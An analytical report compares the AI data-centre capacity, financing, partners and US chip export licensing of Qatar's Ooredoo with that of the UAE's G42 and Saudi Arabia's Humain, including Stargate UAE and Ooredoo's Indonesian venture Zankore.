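# Ooredoo's AI computing compared with the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's

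## What Ooredoo has built and financed

Ooredoo, G42 and Humain are Gulf companies that build AI computing capacity and rent it out. Ooredoo is a publicly traded Qatari telecoms group, majority-owned by the Qatari state. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Its shareholders include Microsoft and the state investor Mubadala. Humain is an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up in May 2025 and controls. G42 and Humain each plan gigawatts of capacity in their home countries. Ooredoo's business in Qatar is far smaller, and its only gigawatt-scale project is in Indonesia.

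They offer what is usually called sovereign compute, which is AI computing located inside a country and subject to its law, usually with the state's backing. A ministry or bank that uses it keeps its data under the jurisdiction of its own courts and regulators. The label overstates the country's independence, since the chips and much of the software come from abroad. Most AI models train and run on GPUs, chips supplied mainly by the US company Nvidia, and the best GPUs need a US export licence.

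Companies seldom publish how many GPUs they own, and a count would mislead anyway, because a chip from 2026 does many times the work of one from 2022. The usual measure of size is therefore IT power, the electricity available to the computers in a data centre, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A server with eight GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 MW runs somewhat under 800 of these GPUs. A data centre's IT power is only an upper limit on the power it uses for AI, because a 20 MW site may be full of ordinary servers running tasks such as payroll.

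### Nvidia, then Oracle

Ooredoo signed its agreement with Nvidia at a telecoms conference in Copenhagen in June 2024. It became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that rent out Nvidia's GPUs over a network. It planned to install "thousands" of the chips in its data centres for customers in Qatar, Algeria, Tunisia, Oman, Kuwait and the Maldives (Ooredoo, 2024). *Nvidia to launch in Middle East amid U.S. curbs on AI exports* (Mills, 2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the price and that Ooredoo would not name the type of chip, which it said would depend on availability and demand. The US government was already restricting sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the region, for fear that Chinese firms would obtain them there. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, still expected his business customers to have services that their competitors would probably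 lack for another 18 to 24 months.

The service opened in Qatar in July 2025 on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, when Nvidia was already shipping their successor, Blackwell. Customers rent the chips, which are housed in Qatari data centres, together with Nvidia's software for building and running models. Ooredoo advertised this as AI "without relying on international providers", which is true of the hosting but not of the chips or software. It did not say at launch how many GPUs the service had. The closest figure in its announcements is the "thousands" it planned in 2024 for six countries.

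In February 2026 Ooredoo took on a second American supplier, signing an agreement with Oracle (2026) for a product named Alloy. Oracle normally runs its own cloud and sells it directly, but under Alloy a partner does both. Ooredoo will sell more than 200 of Oracle's cloud and AI services to government bodies and companies in Qatar, and will run them from its own data centres there so that the data stay in the country. Oracle still owns the software, supports its installation, and updates it as new features reach Oracle's other cloud regions.

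Oracle did not say in its announcement who owns the servers, how large the installation will be or when it will open. Ownership would matter most if the two companies fell out, because Ooredoo would keep the building and the customer relationships but might not keep the machines. Even if Ooredoo owned the machines, nobody would be updating the platform they ran. With Alloy, a Qatari ministry can therefore be sure where its data are stored, but much less sure that the service could continue without an American company.

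### Syntys and the buildings

GPUs need data centres with a lot of power and cooling, and Ooredoo's belong to a separate company, Syntys. Syntys sells colocation, which means it rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. Ooredoo's Qatari AI cloud is one of its tenants. Syntys upgraded existing data centres to house the Hopper servers, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Syntys Powers Ooredoo’s Sovereign AI Cloud Launch in Qatar*.

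Ooredoo carved the company out of its telecoms business under the name MENA Digital Hub and planned to invest $1 billion. The US data centre company Iron Mountain then invested an undisclosed sum as a partner, and the venture took the name Syntys in March 2025. At the time of the partnership, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) described the goal as more than 120 MW of capacity across the Middle East and North Africa.

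Fakhroo has given two different starting points for measuring Syntys's progress. In June 2024 he told Mills that the company had 40 MW. In August 2026 he told Hancock that Syntys had started with 16 MW and had since doubled it (*Qatar’s Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*, 2026). The 40 MW may have included sites that never moved to Syntys, or power for cooling, but neither article has an explanation. The lower figure fits better with Syntys's later capacity. In January 2026 Syntys bought Q Data, an operator of two data centres, from a subsidiary of the Qatar Free Zones Authority. That brought its live capacity in Qatar to 26 MW, with another 7.5 MW under development, according to Capacity's *Ooredoo Group, Syntys acquire Qatar Q Data facilities* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Ooredoo Group net profit rises 12% to QR3.9 billion in 2025* (2026) put the total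 after the purchase at 30 MW.

The 26 MW in Qatar also limits the number of GPUs there. Hopper servers using all of it would hold about 20,000 GPUs, but they certainly don't use it all, because Syntys also houses the machines of cloud companies and other businesses. If Ooredoo had sent, say, 5,000 chips to Doha under its 2024 plan, they would draw between 6 and 7 MW. The actual number of chips could well be lower.

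On 12 November 2026, Syntys (2026) announced that it had broken ground in Qatar on a 20 MW data centre, larger than anything it has bought so far. MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026) lists its intended uses as AI, high-performance computing, general cloud services and hyperscale customers, meaning companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that run clouds worldwide. How much of the 20 MW will power GPUs depends on who rents it.

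### Zankore, in Indonesia

Most of Ooredoo's AI money is going outside Qatar. On 6 August 2026 it launched Zankore in Jakarta with Nvidia, the Finnish network supplier Nokia, and its Indonesian affiliate Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Indonesia's second-largest mobile operator. Zankore is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), which advised Ooredoo on the deal, called it the group's entry into AI compute, although Ooredoo had already been renting out GPUs in Doha for a year. That description suggests the Doha business is small.

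Ooredoo holds 49% of Zankore and has committed about $800 million over five years. According to *Ooredoo leads $800m bet on Indonesia's first AI cloud* (Dina, 2026), Ooredoo brings the capital, Indosat the local market and the execution, Nvidia the GPUs and their software, and Nokia the networking. Indosat seems to direct the venture. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, chairs Zankore, and Citi, which advised on the venture's debt, named Indosat as the client it had supported in both the founding and the financing.

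For the first phase, Zankore plans to place its GPUs in the data centres of several Indonesian providers instead of constructing its own. It will rent the GPUs out, using software that divides them among customers. The software is also meant to find and use power that a site has reserved but is not using. Zankore's backers expect this to provide up to 40% more computing, but nobody can check that figure until the GPUs are running.

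The GPUs are the expensive part, and Zankore is borrowing to buy them. In September 2026 it signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion with Citi, ING, Natixis, United Overseas Bank and Qatar National Bank. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns about half of Qatar National Bank, so Qatari state money backs part of the debt as well as part of the equity. Mayer Brown (2026), the lenders' counsel, advised them on the security for the loan, the GPU contracts and US export controls, which also cover chips for Indonesia.

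Five banks were lending to a one-month-old company to buy hardware that loses value quickly. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*, pointed out that Nvidia is both a shareholder in Zankore and the seller of the GPUs. Zankore says its collaboration with Nvidia includes a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". In such an arrangement, a stronger company typically promises to cover some of the payments if there are too few customers, and takes a share of the income in return. Zankore has not said who promises what. Dina connects the credit support with Indosat's land, power connections and balance sheet. Zankore's wording could equally mean that Nvidia is the guarantor, and some of the demand for Nvidia's chips in Indonesia would then depend on Nvidia's own guarantee.

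Zankore had not built any of the first 100 MW when the loan was signed, according to Dina's 9 September report. It plans to have about 200 MW in the first half of 2027. Fakhroo told Hancock that demand exceeds those 200 MW and that Zankore is "cherry-picking" its tenants by reputation and balance sheet. He said customers had already signed up for about that amount but did not name them.

The 1 GW target is much less firm. In August the aim was to contract 1 GW within three years, rather than to have it running by then. By September Zankore described up to 1 GW as a "long-term ambition" to be reached in phases. The $3.1 billion loan comes to $31 million per megawatt if it all goes on the first 100 MW, or $15.5 million if it covers 200 MW. At those rates, 1 GW would need between $15.5 billion and $31 billion of borrowing, compared with $3.1 billion so far.

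The earnings forecasts also call for caution, because they don't appear to match. The partners expect Zankore to take in about $13 billion over five years and to earn $9 billion of that before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Ooredoo expects its share of those earnings to be around $600 million, but 49% of $9 billion is $4.4 billion, about seven times as much. In a statement carried in Gulf Times' *Ooredoo scales up AI compute ambitions with $800mn investment in Zankore* (2026), Ooredoo says the $600 million is what its *initial* investment should yield. The $9 billion therefore most likely assumes later phases that Ooredoo has not yet paid for. If so, the $600 million is the figure to use, and it is less than the $800 million Ooredoo is investing.

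Indosat already runs GPUs in Indonesia, in its own AI cloud, which predates Zankore. Fakhroo expected this business to reach about 28 MW of GPU capacity by the third quarter of 2026. It took in $33 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and has contracts worth $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion for future years. All 28 MW are for GPUs, whereas the 26 MW that Syntys runs in Qatar serve every kind of customer. So Ooredoo and its affiliate very probably operate more AI computing in Indonesia than Ooredoo does in Qatar, even before Zankore brings any capacity online.

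All of this capacity is outside the Gulf. Zankore's machines will be in Indonesia, subject to Indonesian law and running on Indonesian power. Fakhroo chose the country for its land, its cheap and varied sources of electricity and its young population. He expects further demand from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where power is running short. If Zankore provides sovereign compute for any country, it is Indonesia. Qatar gets a share of the profits and a closer relationship with Nvidia, but the 1 GW should not be counted as Gulf computing capacity.

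### Qatar's other builders

In Qatar, Ooredoo's Syntys competes directly with MEEZA, a listed data centre and IT services firm that grew out of Qatar Foundation's science park. MEEZA runs five data centres. Telecompaper's *Meeza obtains QAR 2 bln more funding to boost data centre capacity* reports a QAR 1.6 billion (about $440 million) financing facility from Qatar's Dukhan Bank for a phase of expansion. This phase includes three new sites and should add about 44 MW, more than Syntys has live in the whole region.

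So far, MEEZA has hired a builder for its new data center, awarding a contract worth over QAR 500 million in September, according to Gulf Times' *MEEZA awards construction contract for new Data Center to Elegancia* (2026). On 2 December 2026 it also leased 3.6 MW of operational capacity to an unnamed global hyperscaler for QAR 444 million, or about $122 million. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* treats the lease as a milestone for Qatar. It may be one, but G42 and Humain measure their projects in hundreds of megawatts.

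Qai has the best claim to be the Qatari state's main AI company. The Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched it as a subsidiary in December 2025, and within days Qai and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. That makes its position similar to Humain's in Saudi Arabia. The state also owns a majority of Ooredoo, but Ooredoo has independent management and other shareholders to answer to, and AI is one of its several businesses.

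Qai, the company with the state's AI mandate, has only just started deploying hardware, and for now it is a tenant in another company's building. In October 2026 it agreed to put its GPUs in one of MEEZA's data centres. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) described this as an initial deployment and gave no figure for its size. Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, Qai's chief operating officer, thanked MEEZA for making it possible to install the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure". The phrase suggests that Qatar's existing data centres limit which chips Qai can install, because Nvidia's newest systems use so much power per rack that they need liquid cooling, which older halls often lack.

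## How the UAE and Saudi projects compare in size and partners

G42 leads a 5 GW project in Abu Dhabi, about 190 times the capacity Syntys has running in Qatar. Humain aims to have 3 GW in Saudi Arabia by 2030. Very little of either project was running in late 2026. By mid-November, nobody had reported any working capacity at the Abu Dhabi site. Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW in use when it launched around the start of September.

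### Stargate UAE and the campus around it

Reports on Abu Dhabi cite figures of 5 GW, 1 GW and 200 MW, which all belong to one project. The 5 GW is the whole UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles and operate it with US companies, and only US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers would get the computing. The first 1 GW is Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. G42 is building the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, or 4% of the campus's capacity, in two buildings.

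G42's data centre subsidiary, Khazna, is building the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). OpenAI will use the computing. TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI and Oracle as the operators of the machines. Nvidia supplies the servers, which use its Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, and the network company Cisco is another supplier. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in the original Stargate venture in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also names SoftBank as a partner in Abu Dhabi, but doesn't specify what it contributes.

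Ooredoo will run Oracle's Alloy software itself, whereas American companies will run the machines in Abu Dhabi, so in that respect the UAE has less control than Qatar has over its smaller cloud. G42 will probably own the chips, though. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes Microsoft as G42's biggest customer and a $1.5 billion investor with a board seat. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that funds from the region were discussing taking part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

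Plans for the other 4 GW are much less settled. In October 2025, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others. OpenAI is still the only company publicly committed to using a large part of the campus.

### Whether the first 200 MW is running

The 200 MW probably was not running by mid-November 2026. UAE Preferred had given the third quarter of 2026 as the target, but on 26 October, after that quarter had ended, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the capacity as expected in 2026. So did a newswire release of 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026).

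*OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, also put the site's capacity at 0 MW on 18 November. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group's latest satellite image of the site, which shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others, dates from 16 November 2025. Epoch AI projected an opening in December 2026 by comparing the two buildings with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman data centre is now due in December 2026 after a delay of more than a year, and another delay there would make the Abu Dhabi estimate much less reliable.

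Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, company statements and the expected availability of chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It estimates that the first 200 MW will provide 253,000 H100-equivalents and cost $7.6 billion, and that the full 1 GW will provide about 2 million and cost $37.9 billion. News reports usually give a cost of $30 billion for the full 1 GW.

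The group's median date for the full 1 GW is January 2028. The group assumes that work on eight more 100 MW buildings started soon after the last image, at somewhat staggered times, and that each building takes about a year and a half. In October 2025, G42 expected to reach the full gigawatt in three years, or around late 2028. The later date seems safer to use because G42 knows its own construction plans and has no obvious reason to understate its speed.

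### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

The war that began in February 2026 has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. After US and Israeli air strikes on its territory, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

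In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Reuters spoke to six people about the UAE's response, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection against air attacks.

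G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's "specifics are subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is consistent with the sources' account, since the first phase can stay on schedule while officials revise the plans for the rest. However, all six sources spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates. For now, the 4 GW beyond Stargate UAE has no announced tenants or settled location. Zanon (2026) wrote in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

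### How many chips a megawatt holds

Humain often states its plans in chips and G42 in megawatts, so comparing them requires a conversion. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* used an estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kW. That is 1.9 kW per chip, or about 2 kW as a rule of thumb. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 1,400 servers, or roughly 100,000 chips.

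On that basis, the 20 MW data centre that Syntys is building in Qatar could hold at most about 10,000 such chips.

Humain's own figures come out higher. In October 2026 it announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW, which it put at about 27,000 GPUs, or 3.1 kW each. The breakdown in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) explains why:

| Part of the expansion | Power | GPUs | Power per GPU |
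|---|---|---|---|
| B300 systems (Blackwell generation) | 14 MW | about 6,000 | 2.3 kW |
| Vera Rubin systems (the next generation) | 70 MW | about 21,000 | 3.3 kW |

Most of the chips are Vera Rubins, which raise the average because each one needs more power. The 2.3 kW for the B300s is also a little above TrendForce's figure. Humain may be including network and storage equipment, while TrendForce counted only the servers.

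A megawatt therefore powers fewer chips with each generation. Syntys's 20 MW would power about 16,000 Hopper GPUs but about 6,000 Vera Rubins. Computing power per megawatt still rises. Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate UAE work out to about 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first 200 MW and 2,200 for the rest, which would get newer chips.

### What Humain has running

In November 2025, Humain announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, across data centres in both Saudi Arabia and the United States. The full 600,000 would need between 1.2 and 2 GW of power, depending on the GPU generation. That same month, Washington approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain.

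The systems now running are tiny by comparison. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reported 1.1 MW in operation, more than 90% of it in use. That is fewer than 500 GPUs at 2.3 kW each. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses them for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. The high utilisation is a good sign, although a cluster this small is easy to fill.

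Humain also runs chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that a system with its MI355X GPUs and Cisco's networking was serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. AMD didn't give the system's size, so Humain's total is unknown. A year earlier, Humain had planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). By the end of August 2026, it could point to one small Nvidia cluster and the AMD system.

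Part of the 84 MW expansion looks like an older plan announced again. In September, Humain said its Nvidia cloud would grow from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027. The expansion announced in October consists of 14 MW of B300s, 20 MW of Vera Rubins for Humain's own cloud and 50 MW of Vera Rubins for an unnamed US customer. The first two parts plus the existing 1.1 MW add up to 35.1 MW. Humain has not said whether the plans overlap, but the match makes it very likely that only the 50 MW is new. In October, the 70 MW of Vera Rubins still depended on final agreements.

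### Oxagon and the other Saudi sites

The clearest case of large-scale construction is at Oxagon, the industrial city within the Neom development on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work there on 100 MW, part of a 360 MW phase of a planned 1.5 GW campus. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gave 2028 as the expected date for the first 100 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that operations would begin in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both schedules are slower than Neom and DataVolt's February 2025 plan, which was to have the whole 1.5 GW working by 2028.

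Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, may take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the capacity under construction there. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the deal as a preliminary framework, so Nebius has not yet committed to the space.

Several other projects are at earlier stages. In August 2026 Humain expanded a contract with the Saudi company MIS from 50 MW to 250 MW, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. Work on the added 200 MW had not yet started. In October Humain was seeking a builder for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). It has also picked an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus, twice its 2030 target for the whole country.

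Adding up these announcements would probably count some megawatts more than once. AMD and Cisco plan up to 250 MW with Humain from 2027, through a joint venture. Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company, announced a new 250 MW data centre with Humain at the same conference. MIS's contract is also for 250 MW. Because AMD makes chips, Together AI brings customers and MIS constructs the buildings, the same site could appear in two or all three announcements.

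Some customers also have financial links to Humain's owners. The oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49% of Humain, and Aramco's venture capital arm led an $800 million funding round for Together AI in July 2026, as Middle East AI News reported. Together AI's contract is therefore weaker evidence of independent demand than one from a company without Saudi funding.

Humain's biggest American customers, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, both agreed to projects in November 2025. Amazon agreed to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a Riyadh "AI Zone", and xAI agreed to develop a site of more than 500 MW with Humain, starting with about 18,000 GB300s (TechAfrica News, 2025). Neither project was included in what Humain and AMD described as running nine months later. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that Amazon's Saudi cloud project was ready to launch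 in 2026, but that may refer to the ordinary cloud region Amazon was already planning in the kingdom, which is separate from the AI Zone.

### How Humain is paying for it

On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for GPUs, enough for about 25 MW. The other $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW.

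Substations take years to build and last for decades, while GPUs lose value quickly, so a sensible buyer orders the substations first and the GPUs as late as possible. That explains the loans more simply than Nexithon Technologies' reading, which is that Humain is betting grid connections will become scarcer than chips. Either way, Humain would need far more money to use the full grid connection that the loans pay for. The GPU loan comes to about $12 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI estimates $38 million per megawatt for Stargate UAE, including buildings.

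Humain aims to reach 3 GW by 2030, up from an earlier target of 1.9 GW. If the Riyadh tender is typical, at $1 billion for 100 MW, the buildings would cost about $30 billion, even if tenants supplied all the chips. Humain has the $667 million in loans and SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in contributions from the deal that brought in Aramco, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Public Investment Fund kept 51% of the company. The fund could put in more, but Humain is also seeking outside money and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hancock (2026) warned in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain could struggle to put its projects in the right order and find customers for them.

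### The three companies side by side

The announced figures below include capacity already under construction, and Ooredoo's Indonesian projects appear separately from its Qatari ones.

| | Ooredoo | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running** | 26 MW in Qatar for all uses, GPU share unpublished; about 28 MW of GPUs expected at its Indonesian affiliate by the third quarter of 2026 | Nothing reported at Stargate UAE by mid-November 2026; Khazna's older sites are open, AI share unknown | 1.1 MW of Nvidia chips; AMD chips, size undisclosed |
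| **Under construction** | 20 MW in Qatar | 200 MW, the first part of Stargate UAE | 100 MW at Oxagon |
| **Announced** | Qatar: no large AI site beyond the 20 MW. Indonesia: about 200 MW in the first half of 2027, up to 1 GW in the long term | 1 GW for Stargate UAE, within a 5 GW campus | 3 GW by 2030, including 1.5 GW planned at Oxagon with no date for the full campus |
| **Suppliers** | Nvidia (chips), Oracle (cloud software) | Nvidia (chips), Cisco | Nvidia and AMD (chips), Cisco (networking) |
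| **Operators** | None: Ooredoo runs its Qatari cloud itself | OpenAI and Oracle | Amazon, for its planned AI Zone |
| **Tenants** | No US tenant named | OpenAI; Microsoft at other G42 sites | xAI and Together AI (both planned), an unnamed US customer (not final) |
| **Investors** | Iron Mountain in Syntys, Nvidia in Zankore | Microsoft in G42 | AMD and Cisco in a joint venture |

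## US chip licences and the assurances attached to them

Ooredoo, G42 and Humain all buy chips that fall under US export controls. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the controls still apply because the designs and much of the manufacturing equipment are American. A seller may need an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship controlled goods to a named buyer. As of December 2026, G42 can receive chips without one, under an exemption that expires in April 2027. Humain's suppliers need licences, and so do Ooredoo's when they ship to Qatar. Shipments to Indonesia also require a licence, but BIS does not enforce this requirement against most buyers.

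### How a chip reaches a Gulf data centre

The seller normally applies for the licence. If Nvidia or a server maker wants to ship hardware to Riyadh, it lists the recipient, the companies that will use the hardware, the quantity and the purpose in its application. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. For the Gulf, their main worry is that the chips could end up being used for China, so they look at the buyer's owners, foreign ties and security.

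BIS can refuse a licence application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Conditions might limit where the buyer installs the chips, who can log in to them or what other equipment shares the network, and they might require regular reports. The exporter holds the licence and is responsible for meeting its conditions, except for any that BIS assigns to the buyer.

After delivery, BIS relies on those reports, the exporter's records and visits. It has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks from using the country's ports and airports, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Sellers also carry out checks. In Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says he expects Nvidia to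 pay more attention to end-use checks, which establish whether a buyer is using the chips as it said it would.

The biggest Gulf licences have involved governments as well as companies. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* describes the talks over Humain's chips. The Commerce Department and the National Security Council represented the US, and Nvidia supplied technical details on permitted uses. Humain negotiated alongside the Saudi communications ministry and the kingdom's data and AI authority. The Saudi side also submitted a plan for how Humain would deploy the chips.

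Washington has much more leverage over chips bought by an American company than over those bought by a Gulf one. Once Humain has its chips, Washington relies on the licence conditions and Saudi cooperation. If Microsoft ships chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, they stay with a company whose headquarters and most valuable assets are within reach of US courts. American owners still need a licence in some places, however, and Amazon would need one to put its own GPUs in Riyadh.

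### From the 2023 controls to the 2025 approvals

BIS groups countries by the type of concern they raise, and group D:4 covers missile technology. Qatar and Saudi Arabia were already in D:4 in the 2011 edition of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, long before the US restricted AI chips. In November 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to D:4 countries, which included most of the Gulf states.

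The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for such chips worldwide (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

The worldwide requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, although the rule is often described as withdrawn. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's policy of not enforcing the rule required notices to Congress and to the head of the GAO, which BIS had not completed (Baker McKenzie, 2026). BIS went back to enforcing roughly the 2023 controls, under which the Gulf states still needed licences.

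G42's obstacle was its history with China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, but doubts persisted in Washington. In October 2025, five months after the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Maccioni of Reuters reported that the deal was still not final because of security concerns about the UAE's ties to China. US officials feared that Beijing could get advanced chips through third parties. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said he was visiting Washington regularly to maintain good relations.

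Microsoft had a shorter wait. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had received licences that September to ship Nvidia GB300s to the UAE. The licences covered computing power equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, under licences from the Biden administration.

G42 and Humain each received approval on 19 November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At about 2 kW a chip, 35,000 GB300s would draw about 70 MW, or roughly a third of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Humain's approval covered only about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it planned to buy, though its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had received "full export control approvals".

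Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) makes clear that the limit is on computing power. Newer chips therefore use it up faster. Humain's latest expansion includes about 21,000 Vera Rubins. If BIS counted each as two GB300s, those alone would count as 42,000. Humain or its suppliers will probably need further approvals, even though the expansion has fewer than 35,000 chips in total.

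The GPUs running in Humain's Nvidia cloud come to under 2% of the 35,000 chips its US approval allowed, though its AMD system, whose size is undisclosed, may also count towards the limit. So far, construction and money seem to have held Humain back more than the limit has.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS exempted the UAE government and ten named companies from the licence requirement for AI chips they receive in the UAE. Combined with the older controls, this leaves the following rules for chips such as the GB300:

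| Destination and recipient | Licence needed in practice? |
|---|---|
| UAE: government agencies | No |
| UAE: G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| UAE: everyone else | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar: everyone | Yes |
| Indonesia: most companies | No |
| Any country: companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | Yes |

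The exemption sets no limit on the number of chips. G42's 2025 approval covered only about a third of the first phase of Stargate UAE, but G42, OpenAI and Oracle can now receive the chips for the rest without a licence.

Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list. It isn't enough for the purchaser to be on it. State-owned corporations don't count as part of the government, and the exemption does not override separate bans on dangerous uses and users. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI, still needs licences, although BIS has promised to review its applications favourably.

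Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said there would no longer be room for the kind of debate the administration had over G42's licences.

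BIS gave several reasons for the change, including the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or countries the rules do not allow. The UAE is now in a group made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies, and Freifeld noted that it is the only member outside the international export control regimes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

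To keep the exemption, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, but Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean having their headquarters in the United States. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A share sale alone would not move G42's headquarters, and the company would find it hard to become American in more than name because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. BIS can also extend the exemption by issuing a notice, which may be easier for both sides.

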